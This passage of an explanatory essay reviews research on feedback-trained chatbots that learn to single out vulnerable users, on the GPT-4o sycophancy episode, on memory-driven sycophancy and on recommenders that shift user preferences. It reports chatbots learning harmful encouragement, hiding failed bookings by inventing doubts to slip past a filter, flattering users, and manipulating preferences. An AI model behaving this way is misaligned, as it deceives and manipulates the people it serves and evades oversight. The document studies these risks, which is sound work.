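A description that calls someone gullible makes the chatbot's task easy, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. They used equal numbers of the two kinds of user.

| What distinguished the users | Result |
|---|---|
| Obvious differences in their messages | The chatbot learned harmful behaviour faster than with the descriptions |
| Subtle differences in their messages | It struggled after one message but had no trouble after two |
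| Nothing in their opening messages | It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded this and 20% of the others |
| Their favourite colour | It learned faster than with the descriptions |

In the last test, users who rewarded harmful replies were described as liking red, for example by mentioning a lucky red armband, and the others as liking blue. Liking red has nothing to do with gullibility, so the chatbot was exploiting a correlation and did not need a theory of why people give in. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

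The test with identical opening messages is closer to learning about a person through conversation. The chatbot had to work out from each user's next message which kind of user it was talking to, and it was often wrong. When the two kinds are equally common, weak evidence is enough to make encouragement worthwhile. If the users who reward encouragement were only 2% of the total, as in the gambling example, the same evidence would leave the chatbot better off being honest. The 2% result shows that a chatbot can learn to identify a small group with a clear label, but not that it can identify one from subtle hints.

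Such labels are plausible, since ChatGPT saved a note about one user's fear of failure. But a note like that predicts what the user will reward much less reliably than the labels do.

### Two attempts at prevention

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when it made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the chatbot was becoming safer.

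They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned to behave badly from borderline conversations it missed.

In the booking setting, filtering could stop the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter missed this even though its input showed the failed booking and its instructions described hiding errors as deceptive. The chatbot had found a less obvious way to score well, as Cursor's Composer did when it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

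### Would real users teach the same lesson?

Language models played all of these users, and the researchers wrote the users' vulnerability into the prompts. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist and reveal their vulnerability, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. In the advice setting, for instance, harmful choices turned out well for the user and led to higher ratings.

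Williams and colleagues mainly reply that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users are vulnerable. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about factual and coding questions. But the people misled were evaluators, and the study didn't test whether a model could single out the vulnerable ones. There doesn't seem to be a published replication of the targeting result with real users, and Williams and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost and the ethical problems.

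Existing records of people's preferences provide a partial check. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining pairs, the two replies were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gaps were often largest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

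So most people don't simply reward flattery, but a minority could, even though the average gap is small. In Community Alignment, one reply was more agreeable than the other in only about 30% of pairs. If 5% of people always chose the more agreeable reply in those pairs and everyone else's choices split evenly, the gap across all pairs would be about 1.5 points, which matches the observed gap.

People also favored agreeable replies more strongly when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement, although the pattern varied between datasets. A system trained on such choices could learn to agree more with people who sound certain. This targeting would be much milder than in the simulations, but it doesn't depend on invented users.

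*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) comes closer to training on live reactions. It describes a model that learned to predict when users would give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates to a chatbot, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the actual rate at 0.95. The researchers warn that the prediction mainly captures positive tone, so a company that used it alone would give tone too much weight. The result shows that a model can accurately predict approval across a population, but ten averages don't show whether it can predict which users will approve.

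Real people may also not divide neatly into gullible and independent. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that compliance on comparable tasks depended on framing, such as appeals to authority or urgency, and concludes that vulnerability isn't necessarily a fixed trait. If so, a permanent label in someone's profile could mislead, and a system would do better to look for signs of how the person feels at the moment.

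### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, a process that took about 24 hours.

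OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback probably amplified the problem. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

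The tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage. Those users seemed to like it. This kind of test is bad at catching a model that has learned to win approval, because the test itself measures approval.

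This is good evidence that users' feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. But it is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode supports the feedback view's claim about approval, but it doesn't test the claim about targeting, because OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users.

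### Does a stored profile make a chatbot more agreeable?

Later studies looked more closely at the effect of memory. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then gave five models descriptions of ten personal conflicts, such as a disagreement over travel, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" All ten came from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

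The table shows how often this happened when the models had no information about the student, and how many percentage points the rate changed when they received the student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them.

| Model | No information | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
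| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The profiles contained less information than the conversations but had a larger effect on three of the models. They came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information about the user. Three models also became more agreeable after reading conversations that had nothing to do with the student. In the two models where the researchers measured it, a better understanding of a student's personality did not significantly change how agreeable the model was.

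The students rated how closely two models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the models access to the students' conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match improved by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when a model had correctly inferred a student's politics. A model therefore needs an accurate picture of users to reflect their politics, although it can tell them they did nothing wrong without knowing anything about them.

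Other tests suggest that the way a system stores memories affects how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used synthetic conversations to compare three memory systems with models that simply read the earlier chats. The memory systems were more sycophantic, and the step that extracts memories from a conversation contributed substantially. That step may record a passing remark as a fact about the user and drop whatever qualified it. *PersistBench* (2026) stored a user's false or extreme beliefs in a model's memory and then asked objective questions. Models repeated the user's bias even though the questions didn't press them to agree.

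In the largest comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to invite unjustified agreement. Each message came from a synthetic user with a profile. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, whereas another user's profile had almost no effect. The researchers had written each message for a particular profile, so the matching profile was also the one most relevant to the message. The result therefore doesn't establish that models use what they know about a person to please them.

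The effect was positive for every model but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It also shrank to about 4 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and maths came between the profile and the message. Giving a model a profile therefore does not always produce a large increase.

Even without a user profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who showed a lot. One would expect training on approval to produce this difference, but the study did not show that it did.

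### Changing users so that they are easier to please

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with replies that people like at first and regret later. But training a system on users' later satisfaction would also reward it for changing what satisfies them.

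Researchers had already studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos a person sees. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. Performative prediction describes how a model's predictions can change people. Krueger and colleagues ask when a system will learn to change people because doing so improves its performance.

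They call an incentive hidden if the system behaves as though it weren't there. For example, a recommender that learns only from the next click gets no feedback on how today's article changed what someone will click on next month. But changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the definition of success stays the same.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating scores half a point less than defecting in the current round but adds a full point to the next. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A program trained to maximize only its score in the current round should defect, and with an ordinary training method it did.

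The researchers then trained many copies of the program at once, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each one still learned only from the current round, but those that had cooperated earlier were now benefiting from it, so the selection favoured them. A company that tests several chatbots on users for weeks and keeps the most popular one is selecting in a similar way. It could end up choosing a chatbot that has changed its users, even if no chatbot was trained to do so.

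In a simulated news service, this kind of selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The audience usually ended up as one type of user. The experiment shows that selection can increase whatever effect exists, but not how much real readers would change, because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article increased interest in its topic. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system has to predict people fairly well before it can benefit from changing them.

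One possible remedy is to keep moving each program to a different copy of its environment, so that another program benefits from any changes it made. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared an ordinary recommender with one penalised for shifting users' preferences. They scored both by how well their recommendations suited simulated users, and the scores depended heavily on which preferences were used for scoring.

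| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender looked better by the preferences it had helped create and much worse by the other two standards. A company that asked users at the end how satisfied they were would probably choose it. The penalty avoids this, but it requires an estimate of what users would have wanted without the recommender's influence. So a developer would need a good model of people to prevent this kind of manipulation, even though a system can learn it without one.
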